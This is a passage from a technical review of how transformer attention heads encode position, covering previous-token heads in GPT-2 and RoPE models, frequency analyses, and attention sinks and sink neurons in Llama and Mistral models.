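- Local kernels decay sharply and cover about the last five tokens. L0H7 is an example.
- Slowly decaying kernels, such as that of L0H9, cover a longer stretch of recent text.
- Nearly uniform kernels, such as that of L0H5, treat all positions about equally.

The shapes of the kernels vary little with the query's content, and a local kernel moves with the current token, so the same head combines word fragments in the same way wherever they occur.

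The effective token count measures a kernel's width:

$$N=\frac{1}{\sum_i K_i^2}$$

If a kernel divides its weight equally among *m* tokens, its effective token count *N* equals *m*. For the kernel in the worked example, *N* is about 2.2. If the weights instead fell by a factor of *e* every 50 tokens, *N* would be about 100. In practice the calculation leaves out roughly the first five positions, because many later heads attend to the start of the text when no other token is useful.

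In the first layer, *P_i* is computed from the position vectors, with the normalisation step approximated. Later layers have no fixed position vectors, so the method estimates *P_i* by averaging a head's keys at each position over about 500 text samples. This assumes that the average content is the same at every position. Averaging can also miss position signals that depend on the text, such as the number of the current sentence. If L4H11 finds the previous token by matching text-dependent signals from earlier heads, its kernel could look much broader than its actual attention.

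*Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* assigns heads 3, 4 and 7 in the first layer of GPT-2 small to a local group and finds that six other heads in that layer have kernels that decay over about 50 tokens. The second layer has many broad kernels, and local kernels are most common in the next few layers. GPT-2 medium shows a similar progression. This order fits the proposed mechanism, in which broad averaging comes first and previous-token heads then use the result, but kernel shapes alone do not show that the previous-token heads use the broad heads' output.

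Kernels also distinguish heads that otherwise look alike. L0H1, L0H5 and L0H10 all attend to earlier copies of the current token. The kernels of L0H1 and L0H10 favour nearby copies, while L0H5 can attend to copies almost anywhere in the text.

A more formal test of whether a head is positional keeps the last token fixed and shuffles the earlier ones. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) calls a head positional if its attention stays at the same positions, and symbolic if its attention moves with the tokens. The paper proves that a head can be close to both only if its attention is nearly uniform. If a head were exactly both, tokens A and B would get the same score at position 1, and B would get the same score at positions 1 and 2, so A at position 1 and B at position 2 would also have equal scores. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026)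 applies measures based on this test to models with RoPE.

If L2H2 works as described, it should count as positional on most inputs, even though its penalty depends on content. The penalty applies to the last token, which the test does not move, so the attention pattern would change only if the earlier text also contained that token.

### First-layer attention from the weights

In GPT-2's first layer, the model's weights are enough to show how a preference for nearby tokens arises. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied how the 124-million-parameter model combines word fragments such as "sap" and "iens" into a unit. They split each first-layer attention score into six terms:

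$$s_{ij}=\frac{e_i^\top We_j+p_i^\top Wp_j+p_i^\top We_j+e_i^\top Wp_j}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}+\frac{b^\top e_j+b^\top p_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here *W* is the head's QK matrix, and the normalisation step divides each vector by σ. The first four terms are the combinations of words and positions. The last two depend only on the token that the head attends to. They come from the constant bias that GPT-2 adds to every query, and *b* is this bias combined with the key matrix.

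The term *bᵀp_j* rises almost steadily with position *j*. Although it contains only the absolute position of the attended token, the causal mask turns it into a preference for recent tokens. A query at position 200 can attend only to positions 0 to 200, so position 200 gets the highest score. If the slope is constant, each step back lowers the score by the same amount, as in ALiBi. This is also the rising part of the pattern in L2H2, but here it can be traced directly to the weights.

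The position–position term, *p_iᵀWp_j*, rises and falls like a wave but also favours nearby tokens. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two position terms and applied the softmax, attention concentrated on recent tokens and the wave almost disappeared. A distant peak in the wave still has a low total score if the steady slope lowers it enough.

On real text, with queries at position 500, head 7's attention closely followed the pattern predicted from position alone. Head 1's did not, because its word–word term ranges from about −50 to 100 and outweighs its position terms, which vary by only about 40 over most positions.

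Removing the word–word term, either pure position term or the bias term for words changed the attention weights more than removing either mixed term. In head 7, the bias term for words favours rare tokens (a correlation of −0.68 with word frequency). The head's word–word term gives high scores to pairs of tokens that often occur together. For "iens", the highest-scoring token in the vocabulary is "sap". Head 7 therefore selects tokens that are both nearby and likely to belong with the current one, rather than always copying the previous token.

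*Simply reverse engineering* finds the same rising bias terms in the first layer. The slopes are steepest in heads 3 and 7, followed by head 4, which are the three heads with local kernels. Head 5 instead favours the start of the text. *Simply reverse engineering* approximates the normalisation step, which made the scores in one example 0.5 to 1 too low, whereas Kamoda and colleagues include the step in full. The agreement between the two analyses is therefore better evidence for the overall shape of the terms than for their exact values.

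Neither analysis tests what the model does with the first-layer outputs, and the split does not apply to many newer models. Kamoda and colleagues point out that Llama 3 and Gemma have no query biases, so they lack the terms that produce the steady slope in GPT-2.

### Smaller and newer models

In shallow models, the evidence fits the lookup hypothesis better. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* studies a two-layer, attention-only model from the TransformerLens software library. When the first layer receives only the position vectors, head L0H3's scores at position 8 are highest for position 7, the previous token. Positions 6 and 8 come next, with roughly equal scores. A lookup would produce this pattern.

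With position vectors alone, L0H3 gives essentially all of its attention to the previous token. With random tokens added, it splits its attention mainly between the previous token and BOS, and positions 6 and 8 get about 0.07 each. Another first-layer head attends most to the token two places back. With position vectors alone, it gives 0.59 of its attention to that token, 0.28 to the previous token and about 0.10 to the token three places back.

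Depth may explain the difference. In a two-layer model, a previous-token head that feeds an induction head must be in the first layer, where it has no earlier attention outputs to read. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studies a two-layer model with 3 million parameters whose two previous-token heads are both in the first layer. GPT-2 small has more layers, so it can build the signal over several of them.

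Even a one-layer model can learn the task in a simple form. Liu, in *Sparse attention 4* (2026), trained one to output the third of four random tokens, with two-number embeddings and a vocabulary of 30. The model failed without position vectors. With them, it learned to give the third position a vector pointing roughly opposite to the other three. For the direction *s* = (1, 1) that separates them, the learned query–key matrix *M* gives

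$$s^\top Ms=-0.41+1.35+0.19-2.25\approx-1.1$$

Because the result is negative, positions on the same side get lower scores and positions on opposite sides get higher ones. The last token therefore attends to the third and gives itself a low score, as in L2H2, but here the match is between positions rather than words. Since the query always comes from position 4, the model only has to find one fixed position. Liu's analysis does not show how a head finds the previous token from every position in a long text.

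Newer studies have found previous-token behaviour in other designs but have not established that it works as it does in GPT-2. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined the 192 heads of a small model that computes keys and values from a shared compressed vector. Using 50 short stories, it found previous-token heads across layers 1 to 5, identifying them by the share of attention they gave to the preceding token. This measure does not show how the heads find that token.

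Whole heads may also be the wrong unit for describing the mechanism. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into many simple parts. They trained the parts so that, on any given input, all but a few could be removed with little effect on the output, even when the removals were chosen to do the most damage. Many parts of the attention weights spanned several heads. Goodfire, the company where much of the team works, reports that previous-token behaviour in this model involves one query part and one key part that are spread across heads and seem to work together. If the same is true of GPT-2, its six early previous-token heads could be pieces of a smaller number of shared mechanisms.

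## Attention by distance in models with rotary embeddings

GPT-2's sharpest previous-token head depends on attention in earlier layers. In a model with RoPE, a single head can attend to the previous token as early as the first layer, because rotating the queries and keys makes its attention scores depend directly on the distance between tokens.

### Why the score depends only on the offset

RoPE rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key, treating each pair as a vector in a plane. If a pair rotates by *g* radians per token, it rotates by *gi* radians in the query at position *i* and by *gj* radians in the key at position *j*.

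The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose that angle, measured from the key to the query, is φ before the rotation. Turning the arrows changes the angle to φ + *gi* − *gj* and leaves the lengths alone, so the two positions matter only through their difference, *r* = *i* − *j*. The whole score adds up the contributions of all the pairs:

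$$s(r)=\sum_{m=1}^{d/2}|q_m|\,|k_m|\cos(g_m r+\varphi_m),\qquad g_m=\theta^{-2(m-1)/d}$$

Here *d* is the number of dimensions in a query, and θ, called the base, is usually 10,000. The first pair turns by 1 radian per token, so it completes a turn every 6.3 tokens. Google's Gemma 7B has 256-dimensional queries and therefore 128 frequencies. Each pair turns about 7% more slowly than the one before, and the slowest takes about 58,000 tokens to complete a turn.

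The tokens still affect the score, because the lengths and the angle φ come from the query and the key. A head that attends purely by distance must keep its queries and keys almost the same for every token.

### A previous-token head in one layer

Suppose a head gives every token the same key, and a query that is this key turned back by one step. At position 58, the query turns forward by 58 steps, so it ends up 57 steps ahead of the key's original direction. The key at position 57 has also turned forward by 57 steps, so the two vectors point the same way and the score is at its maximum. In the formula, φ is −*g*, and each pair contributes a multiple of cos(*g*(*r* − 1)).

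With one frequency of 1 radian per token and a scale of 10, the score is 10 cos(*r* − 1). At distances *r* = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the scores are 5.4, 10, 5.4 and −4.2. If only these four tokens are visible, the previous token gets about 98% of the attention.

This head fails in longer text because the cosine repeats, returning to 0.96 at distance 7. With eight visible tokens, the previous token gets 59% of the attention and the token seven places back gets 40%. Adding a second pair at 0.1 radians per token, also with a scale of 10, changes these shares to 88% and 10%. The table gives each token's attention weight as a multiple of the previous token's.

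| Distance | Cosine, 1 radian | Cosine, 0.1 radians | Weight, first pair only | Weight, both pairs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −0.42 | 0.98 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.31 | 1.00 | below 0.01 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The fast pair separates the previous token from its neighbours, and the slow pair rules out most of the distant repeats. At distance 64 both pairs have rotated almost back to their starting angles, so the false match returns. A third pair at 0.01 radians per token would reduce the false match's weight to 0.13. *WavePrune* (2026) instead removes the repeats by fitting a local attention pattern to each frequency.

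Barbero and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.3 that a RoPE head can put as much of its attention as desired on the current or the previous token, for texts up to any fixed length. A single NoPE head cannot do this. Their proof uses the construction above. No nonzero whole number of 1-radian steps equals a whole number of full turns, so no other token's score ties with the previous token's. Increasing the norms of the queries and keys widens the gap between the scores.

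With a single frequency, the lengths would have to be extreme. The cosine at distance 45 is 0.99984, so reducing the weight of a token there to 1% of the previous token's weight would require a scale of about 29,000. The theorem shows what is possible, but a trained head needs several frequencies to do the same with moderate lengths.

### Positional heads in Gemma 7B

To find out which frequencies Gemma 7B uses, Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of each query pair and key pair on ten quotations from Shakespeare. The product of the two lengths is the most a pair can add to an attention score, so short pairs have little influence. In every layer, the slow pairs were much longer on average than the fast ones. Fast pairs were long mainly in the first and last layers. The values, which RoPE does not rotate, showed no such pattern.

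Of the 16 heads in the first layer, heads 5 and 8 have unusually long fast-rotating pairs, especially in the keys. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one.

If these heads follow the construction in the theorem, the query and the rotated key should point in nearly the same direction at the chosen distance. The score would then be close to its upper limit, the product of their lengths. The score for the current token in head 5 was typically 70% to 81% of this limit, but the score for the previous token in head 8 reached only 18% to 45%.

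Barbero and colleagues describe what Gemma learned as strikingly similar to their construction, a description that fits head 5 better than head 8. But head 8 can attend sharply without perfect alignment. In all the examples they list, its score for the previous token was at least 10 higher than for the current one, so after the softmax the previous token gets more than 20,000 times as much attention.

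They found that Llama 3.1 8B, whose base is 500,000 instead of 10,000, also uses slow pairs more than fast ones. In both models, the longest pairs rotate at a few ten-thousandths of a radian per token or slower, and Llama's larger base gives it more pairs in that range. One head in Llama's last layer relies on fast pairs and attends to the current token. They do not show a previous-token head in Llama, so they replicate only part of the Gemma result.

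### Queries and keys that barely depend on the words

The construction needs queries and keys that stay nearly constant while the tokens vary. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*. Using 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens each, they looked for heads that give at least 10% of their attention, on average, to one fixed offset. They found such heads in all three models for offsets below 5.

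In these heads, the queries, the keys or both point in almost the same direction for every token before rotation. On average across the heads, a single direction accounts for more than 90% of the squared length of at least one of the two sets. The residual stream vectors these are computed from vary much more, so the head's weights must remove most of the differences between tokens.

For first-layer heads in Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues trace this to the token embeddings, which all share a component along one direction. The query and key matrices amplify that component. In Qwen, they attribute the effect to large constant biases that the model adds to its queries and keys.

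Such heads should work on any text, and they mostly did when the researchers replaced the prompts with random tokens. Most of the heads kept more than half of their average attention at the chosen offset, and many gave it more attention than they had with the original prompts. Repeated tokens disrupt GPT-2's previous-token heads, but they should cause few problems for a head whose queries and keys hardly depend on the token. This experiment did not test repeated tokens separately.

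### Does RoPE make attention fade with distance?

Su and colleagues justified RoPE partly by arguing that it makes attention scores shrink as tokens get further apart. Their argument assumes a query and a key that point the same way. The cosines in the score then all equal 1 at distance zero, and their values diverge as the distance grows, so their sum tends to fall.

If the query and key start out misaligned, the score can rise with distance rather than fall. For example, rotating the query back by 500 steps puts the maximum score 500 tokens back. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any distance, some key gives a score that peaks at that distance. They also show that if the entries of the query and key are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance.

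This refutes the claim that rotation by itself forces attention to fade with distance, but it doesn't show that trained models use all distances equally. Cheng and colleagues found heads that favour offsets above 1,000, but the average attention at those offsets was only about 0.001. If attention were uniform over their 6,000-token prompts, it would average about 0.0004 at an offset of 1,000. The strong positional heads they found all attend to the current token or to one of the four before it.

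### Words at the low frequencies

A slow pair hardly turns between nearby tokens, so a head can use it to compare words almost regardless of distance. One head in Gemma 7B combines this comparison with a fast signal to attend to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. In "I'm", for instance, "m" attends to the apostrophe.

Barbero and colleagues conclude from the lengths of the pairs that the fast ones pick out the previous position. The attention to BOS comes mainly from the 119th pair, which turns by about 0.0002 radians per token. For ordinary tokens, the average query in this pair is (−4.1, 11.3) and the average key is (11.2, −3.5), and their dot product is −85.5. The BOS key is (−2.5, 1.3), and its dot product with the same query is +24.9. Dividing both dot products by 16, the square root of the query's dimension (256), gives about −5.3 for ordinary tokens and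 +1.6 for BOS.

Summed over all the pairs, the score is about 2 for BOS, about 7 for a preceding apostrophe, and between roughly 0 and −12 for other tokens. Because its score is 5 higher, the apostrophe gets about 150 times as much attention as BOS. When there is no apostrophe, BOS has the highest score.

Even a slow pair eventually turns far enough to change the sign of its contribution. Over Gemma's context of 8,000 tokens, the 119th pair makes about a quarter turn. If the average vectors above hold at every position, the contribution for BOS stays positive throughout that range but becomes negative after about 11,000 tokens, at which point the head's default would stop working.

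Theorem 6.1 extends this argument to any head with one frequency. In a long enough text, rotation can put almost any angle between the same query and key, so the relevant token can get a negative score while an irrelevant one gets a positive score. Such a head therefore cannot attend reliably to a chosen word wherever it occurs. The proof does not cover heads that combine several frequencies, and it does not give the text length at which a real model should fail.

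Barbero and colleagues suggest that this is why a larger base helps with long inputs. Over Llama 3's context of 128,000 tokens, the slowest pair would complete about two turns with a base of 10,000, but it completes only a small fraction of a turn with a base of 500,000.

They also tested a more direct remedy, called *p*-RoPE, which leaves the slowest pairs unrotated. These pairs still contribute to the score, but by an amount that no longer depends on distance. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch on 8,192-token inputs from either Wikipedia or FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. The table shows the resulting perplexities.

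| Pairs rotated | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (NoPE) | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| All, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| Fastest 75% | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest 75% | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Fastest 25% | 4.530 | 6.511 |

Leaving the slowest quarter unrotated improved perplexity by about 0.5% on Wikipedia and hardly at all on FlanV2. These differences are too small to establish an improvement, but they suggest that a model of this size doesn't need the slowest rotations for inputs of this length. The expected benefit is for much longer contexts, which the researchers lacked the resources to test.

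The fastest quarter of the pairs also matters less than the Gemma heads might suggest. When their rotation is removed, no pair turns faster than 0.1 radians per token, yet perplexity changed very little. A model trained this way can presumably use the next-fastest pairs for its positional heads, with larger query and key norms to make up for the slower rotation.

An intervention on a trained model gives stronger evidence that low frequencies carry content. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) studied retrieval heads in OLMo-2, which find a requested fact in a long text, by zeroing 16 dimensions in each of the 30 strongest heads at once. Zeroing the slowest-rotating dimensions lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.885 on inputs of 4,096 tokens, while zeroing the fastest had no effect. Zeroing the slowest dimensions in other heads of the same layers also had no effect.

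### Removing rotation from trained heads

The lengths of a head's pairs show which frequencies could matter. To test which ones do, Cheng and colleagues divided the frequencies into fast, medium and slow thirds, left six pairs from one third unrotated, and recalculated the attention of each fixed-offset head. In all three models, leaving fast pairs unrotated reduced attention at the chosen offset the most, and leaving slow pairs unrotated reduced it the least.

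*Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) removes the contribution of one frequency at a time from a head's scores and measures the change in the head's whole attention pattern. Heads that strongly tended to retrieve distant information depended more on lower frequencies, while the others often depended on higher ones. Both experiments measured the effect on attention patterns, not on the model's predictions.

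Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, connected a positional head to behaviour. The cosine for each pair splits into two parts:

$$\cos(gr+\varphi)=\cos\varphi\cos(gr)-\sin\varphi\sin(gr)$$

The cosine part is the same for a token *r* places before the current one and a token *r* places after it, so only the sine part distinguishes the two directions. In the example with one frequency, removing the sine part leaves a score of 5.4 cos *r*, which is highest for the current token. With four visible tokens, the previous token's share of the attention drops from 98% to 8%.

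Li removed the sine part from each head of three RoPE models, one head at a time, and measured how well the model continued repeated random sequences. This task relies on induction heads, which need a previous-token head. The table shows the head in each model where the removal had the largest effect.

| Model | Head (layer.head) | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pythia-410m | 5.2 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
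| Pythia-1.4B | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.26 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

In Pythia-410m, the change is equivalent to the correct token's typical probability falling from 59% to 11%. Each of the three heads was the strongest or second-strongest previous-token head in its model. The loss changed by less than 0.01 for at least 92% of heads. Most of the other strong previous-token heads had no measurable effect, perhaps because several of them perform the same function.

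This is good evidence that these models use rotation to pass information from one token to the next. It does not show which frequencies are responsible, because Li removed the sine part at all of them. One could test the role of high frequencies directly by removing only the fast pairs from head 14.26 in Llama and measuring the same loss.

A model can also learn the task without the sine part. Li trained small two-layer models with a penalty that pushed the sine part to zero. These models took about 1.4 times as long to develop the induction circuit but then performed just as well. Their previous-token heads' scores still peaked one token back. A score without the sine part is symmetric, so it must also peak one token ahead, but the causal mask hides that token.

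It is less clear how high the important frequencies are. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* classifies heads by whether their attention follows positions or tokens. It applied its scores to each frequency separately in Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 models, and found that positional behaviour was strongest at moderately high frequencies. At the very highest frequencies, attention was close to uniform, whereas Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma's positional heads rely on those frequencies.

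The difference may come partly from how attention was measured. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* averages attention over blocks of neighbouring tokens before comparing them. A pair that turns by 1 radian per token completes a cycle in about six tokens, so averaging over a block of that size would remove most of its variation. The paper also reports experiments on models trained with a single head, in which the frequencies available to the head were controlled. Heads limited to low frequencies did poorly on a positional task, and heads limited to high frequencies did poorly on a symbol-matching task.

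The useful frequency also depends on how much text a head must cover. *AdaRoPE* (2026) trained small models to report whether a marked token lay within a window, and found that each used only a narrow band of frequencies, which depended on the window's size. Wide windows need low frequencies, whose waves take many tokens to rise and fall.

### Predicting a head's role from its weights

In RoPE models, the query and key matrices limit how strongly distance can affect a head's scores, whatever the text. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, turns this into a single number for each head:

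$$\rho=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{r\in D}\frac{\lVert W_Q^\top(R^r-I)W_K\rVert^2}{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K\rVert^2},\qquad D=\{1,2,4,8,\ldots\}$$

The denominator measures the head's QK matrix without rotation, and the numerator measures how much a rotation by *r* tokens changes it. Each distance *r* is twice the previous one, up to the model's context length. If ρ is zero, the scores do not depend on position at any of these distances. For a head that uses one pair and weights its two dimensions equally, each term is 2(1 − cos *gr*), where *g* is the pair's rotation per token. This term is 0.92 at *r* = 1 if *g* is 1 radian, but only 0.01 at *r* = 1,024 if *g* is 0.0001 radians.

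Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head behaved as an induction head in four models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to −0.74, and the ten strongest induction heads in each model were among the 30% of heads with the lowest ρ. This makes sense because an induction head has to match a word at any distance. But a low ρ alone does not identify an induction head, and a high ρ shows only that a head could use position. Bento did not test whether ρ predicts previous-token heads.

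Li's measure applies to models with rotary embeddings (RoPE). It calculates how much of the total size of the eigenvalues of a head's QK matrix is imaginary. The eigenvalues have imaginary parts when the matrix rotates vectors as well as stretching them. Li ranked all the heads in each model by this share and took the median rank of the five strongest previous-token heads. It was between the 79th and 89th percentiles in the three RoPE models, but between the 14th and 26th in GPT-2 small, OPT-1.3B, GPT-Neo-1.3B and BLOOM-1b1, which use learned position vectors or ALiBi. The two ranges don't overlap, although seven models are a small sample.

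Li suggests that previous-token heads in models with learned position vectors can work by matching the vectors of neighbouring positions, which requires no rotation. The averaging experiments in GPT-2 small are evidence against that explanation for L4H11, but matching signals from earlier heads could produce a similar pattern in the weights.

Li could not reliably use weights from early in training to identify the heads that would become previous-token heads. In two Pythia models, Li tracked a related measure, the share of a head's rotated QK weights that belongs to the sine part. At step 512, the head that became the best previous-token head ranked near the bottom on this measure. By step 1,000, it had risen to the top tenth, and its previous-token score had risen from 0.37 to 0.95.

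### A separate channel for position

Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model, gives position its own part of each query and key. The model compresses each token's residual stream into a short vector and computes the values and most of each key from it, without rotation. A smaller part of the key comes directly from the stream, and RoPE rotates only this part. Apart from scaling, the score is

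$$s_{ij}=q_i^{\text{content}}\cdot k_j^{\text{content}}+(q_i^{\text{rot}})^\top R^{\,j-i}\,k_j^{\text{rot}}$$

The first term cannot depend directly on distance, so it provides a stable channel for content, as *p*-RoPE does by leaving low-frequency pairs of dimensions unrotated. The second term can still depend on words, because its query and key come from the residual stream.

*Through the Bottleneck* studied this design in a model with 114 million parameters, which uses 48 dimensions for the first term and 16 for the second. The model's strongest previous-token head, head 3 in layer 3, gives the preceding token 97% of its attention, and another in layer 10 gives it 95%. A model can evidently have sharp previous-token heads even when the rotated part is small, but the study did not remove that part to check whether these heads depend on it.

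The compressed vector keeps some information about absolute position, even though RoPE never rotates it, so the paper's conclusion that the vector discards position is too strong. In layer 12, a probe on the vector placed tokens in the correct one of 16 position ranges 21.7% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance and 37.2% for a probe on the full residual stream. The vector does represent content more strongly than position, since the probe correctly identified whether a token referred to a character in the story 95.5% of the time.

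*Through the Bottleneck* also ranked the layers by how important their compressed vectors were. The researchers added noise to the embeddings of early tokens, measured how much each layer's compressed vectors changed, and weighted that change by how much the correct token's probability fell. They did not restore the original vectors to see whether the prediction recovered, and they acknowledge that the ranking is correlational. Rotating the 16 position dimensions as if the token were elsewhere, while keeping the compressed vector fixed, would test the division between content and position more directly.

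## How a model recognises the first position

RoPE gives a head the distance between two tokens but not their absolute positions. Yet most heads in Llama-type models give much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. A token that attracts attention this way is called an attention sink. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 94% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B give the first token more than 30% of their attention.

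The causal mask helps these models distinguish the first token. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output in layer 0 contains a single value vector, while later tokens get a weighted average of several. (Layers and heads are numbered from zero here, unless noted.) Early MLP layers respond to this difference by writing a very large vector in a fixed direction. Later heads attend to the key computed from that vector.

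### One value or an average

Peng and colleagues model the first step with value vectors on a cone. Each vector has length 1. It combines a direction *u*, which all tokens share, with a random direction *s_i* at right angles to it, which differs from token to token:

$$v_i=a\,u+\sqrt{1-a^2}\,s_i$$

The expected dot product of two different values is *a*², and that of a value with itself is 1. If a head gives token *i* the weight *p_i*, the expected squared length of its output is therefore

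$$\mathbb{E}\,\Bigl\lVert\sum_i p_i v_i\Bigr\rVert^2=a^2+(1-a^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

Averaging leaves the shared part at full length, while the token-specific parts partly cancel. The table shows this effect for uniform attention and *a*² = 0.5.

| Tokens attended to | Sum of squared weights | Expected squared length | Portion from the shared part |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 67% |
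| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 91% |

Attention outputs in real models also get shorter at later positions. In Llama 3.1 8B without a BOS token, the layer-0 attention output has an average length of 0.87 at index 0, 0.82 at index 1 and 0.59 at index 64. The drop from index 0 to index 64 is 32%, close to the 29% that the mathematical model approaches in long texts when *a*² is 0.5. The drop from the first token to the second is only 6%, compared with 13% in the worked example, perhaps because real attention is less even. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first two lengths are 1.04 and 1.03, so length alone hardly separates the first token from the second.

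Length does not seem to be the feature that triggers the sink. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, changed the attention output *o* of the token at index 10 in Llama 2 7B. They amplified its deviation from the average value vector μ:

$$o'=\mu+\lambda\,(o-\mu)$$

This token became a sink as λ increased. Multiplying the whole output by λ did not make it one. The cone model can account for both results if the MLP responds to the proportion of the vector that comes from the shared part. Amplifying the deviation lowers that proportion, as if the token had averaged over fewer other tokens, while scaling the whole vector leaves it unchanged. Neither paper tests this interpretation.

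Peng and colleagues' cone model implies that the first token's attention output has a less consistent direction across texts than later tokens' outputs, contrary to what they argue. With *a*² = 0.5, two single values from different texts have an expected cosine of 0.5, while two averages of ten values have a cosine of about 0.91. The first token's direction becomes fixed only after the MLPs have acted on it.

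Li and colleagues tested the role of the mask more directly by preventing the token at index 10 from attending to any earlier token, while later tokens attended as usual. The isolated token became a new sink in Llama 2 7B, and a similar edit had the same effect in Llama 3 8B. This is strong evidence that the circuit detects a token that has attended only to itself, which in normal use is always the first token.

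Llama 2 has an additional way to make the first token stand out. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, found that a token's query and key are nearly perpendicular in Llama 2's first-layer heads, so each token tends to attend to other tokens, except the first, which can attend only to itself. For many words, the output of a single head is enough to distinguish the first token from later ones, and which head does this depends on the word. Yona and colleagues found this first-layer behaviour only in Llama 2, although the later steps also occur in other models.

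### Sink neurons

A neuron in a Llama MLP takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the results:

$$\text{activation}=\text{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(w\cdot x)$$

SiLU(*z*) is close to *z* when *z* is large and positive, and close to zero when *z* is large and negative. If both sums are large and positive, doubling them roughly quadruples the activation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) attributes the huge first-token vectors to a few early MLP layers that amplify one shared direction in this way.

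In Llama 2 7B, much of the effect comes from neuron 7890 in layer 1. Li and colleagues noticed its unusually large input weights, and Yona and colleagues found it by ranking neurons by how much they add to the residual stream at BOS. It responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to later ones in ordinary text. The position neurons in OPT and GPT-2 instead switch on and off over ranges of positions. Neuron 7890 writes mainly to a few entries of the stream, including entry 2533. After the normalisation before layer 2, that entry has a size of 1.26 at the first token, compared with 0.005 for the average entry.

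The normalised vector is therefore nearly the same for every text, and so is the key that each head computes from it. A head attends to the first token if its queries usually point in the direction of this key. Peng and colleagues found the same convergence in Llama 3.1 8B without a BOS token. Their texts began with different words, but after two layers the first-token vectors all pointed in almost the same direction.

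Yona and colleagues tested the candidates by setting their outputs to zero. In all four models they examined, this greatly reduced the length of the residual stream vector at BOS. They call the neurons that passed this test sink neurons. The plots show vector lengths, so they give more direct evidence of the neurons' role in producing the large vector than of their effect on attention.

### Removing the BOS token

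Llama and Mistral models place a BOS token at the start of every text, so they could also recognise the first position from that token's embedding. Peng and colleagues removed BOS and measured the sink rate, the percentage of heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention.

| Model | All layers, with BOS | All layers, without BOS | Layer 2 onward, with BOS | Layer 2 onward, without BOS |
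|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.69 | 89.40 | 95.39 | 95.35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.32 | 79.49 | 91.53 | 90.85 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87.45 | 1.87 | 87.91 | 1.92 |

In the Llama models, removing BOS greatly changes the sink in the layers before layer 2 but hardly changes it from layer 2 onward. The averages for Llama 3.1 8B imply a sink rate in layer 1 of about 99% with BOS and close to zero without it. BOS always has the same embedding, so the model can recognise it almost immediately, whereas an ordinary first word becomes a sink only after two layers have processed it.

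In Mistral, the sink depends almost entirely on BOS. Peng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this is because Mistral uses sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a limited stretch of recent text. In long texts, later tokens can't attend to the first token, so the model may never learn to use it without BOS. Yona and colleagues found that in an older Mistral model, 7B Instruct v0.1, repeated ordinary words activate the same neurons as BOS does, which complicates this explanation.

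### Repeated words that look like the first token

Some models eventually produce unrelated text when a user asks them to repeat one word many times. Yona and colleagues trace this failure to the first-position circuit. Suppose a text has a five-token opening followed by many copies of "the". With uniform attention, the opening gets 20% of the attention after 20 copies and 1% after 500. The rest goes to the copies, whose value vectors are identical and so average to that same vector.

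The output at the last "the" therefore approaches what it would be if "the" were the only token in the text. Yona and colleagues prove that this holds for the whole network as the number of copies grows, for RoPE and other bounded encodings that affect only queries and keys. When every token is identical, including the first, the two outputs are exactly equal.

The first step was tested in Llama 2 with inputs made of BOS, a short prefix and 500 copies of a word. For each of the four words tried, the first attention layer's output was close to its output for that word alone, without BOS. With enough copies, the sink neurons respond to the repeated word as if it were the first token, and later heads give it far too much attention. The table shows how many copies this took in each model.

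| Model | Layer | Sink neurons | Copies needed |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Llama 1 7B | 2 | 7003 | 450 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 7890, 10411 | 1,000 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1 | 198, 2427 | 4,000 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1 | 7310, 8572 | 1,200 |

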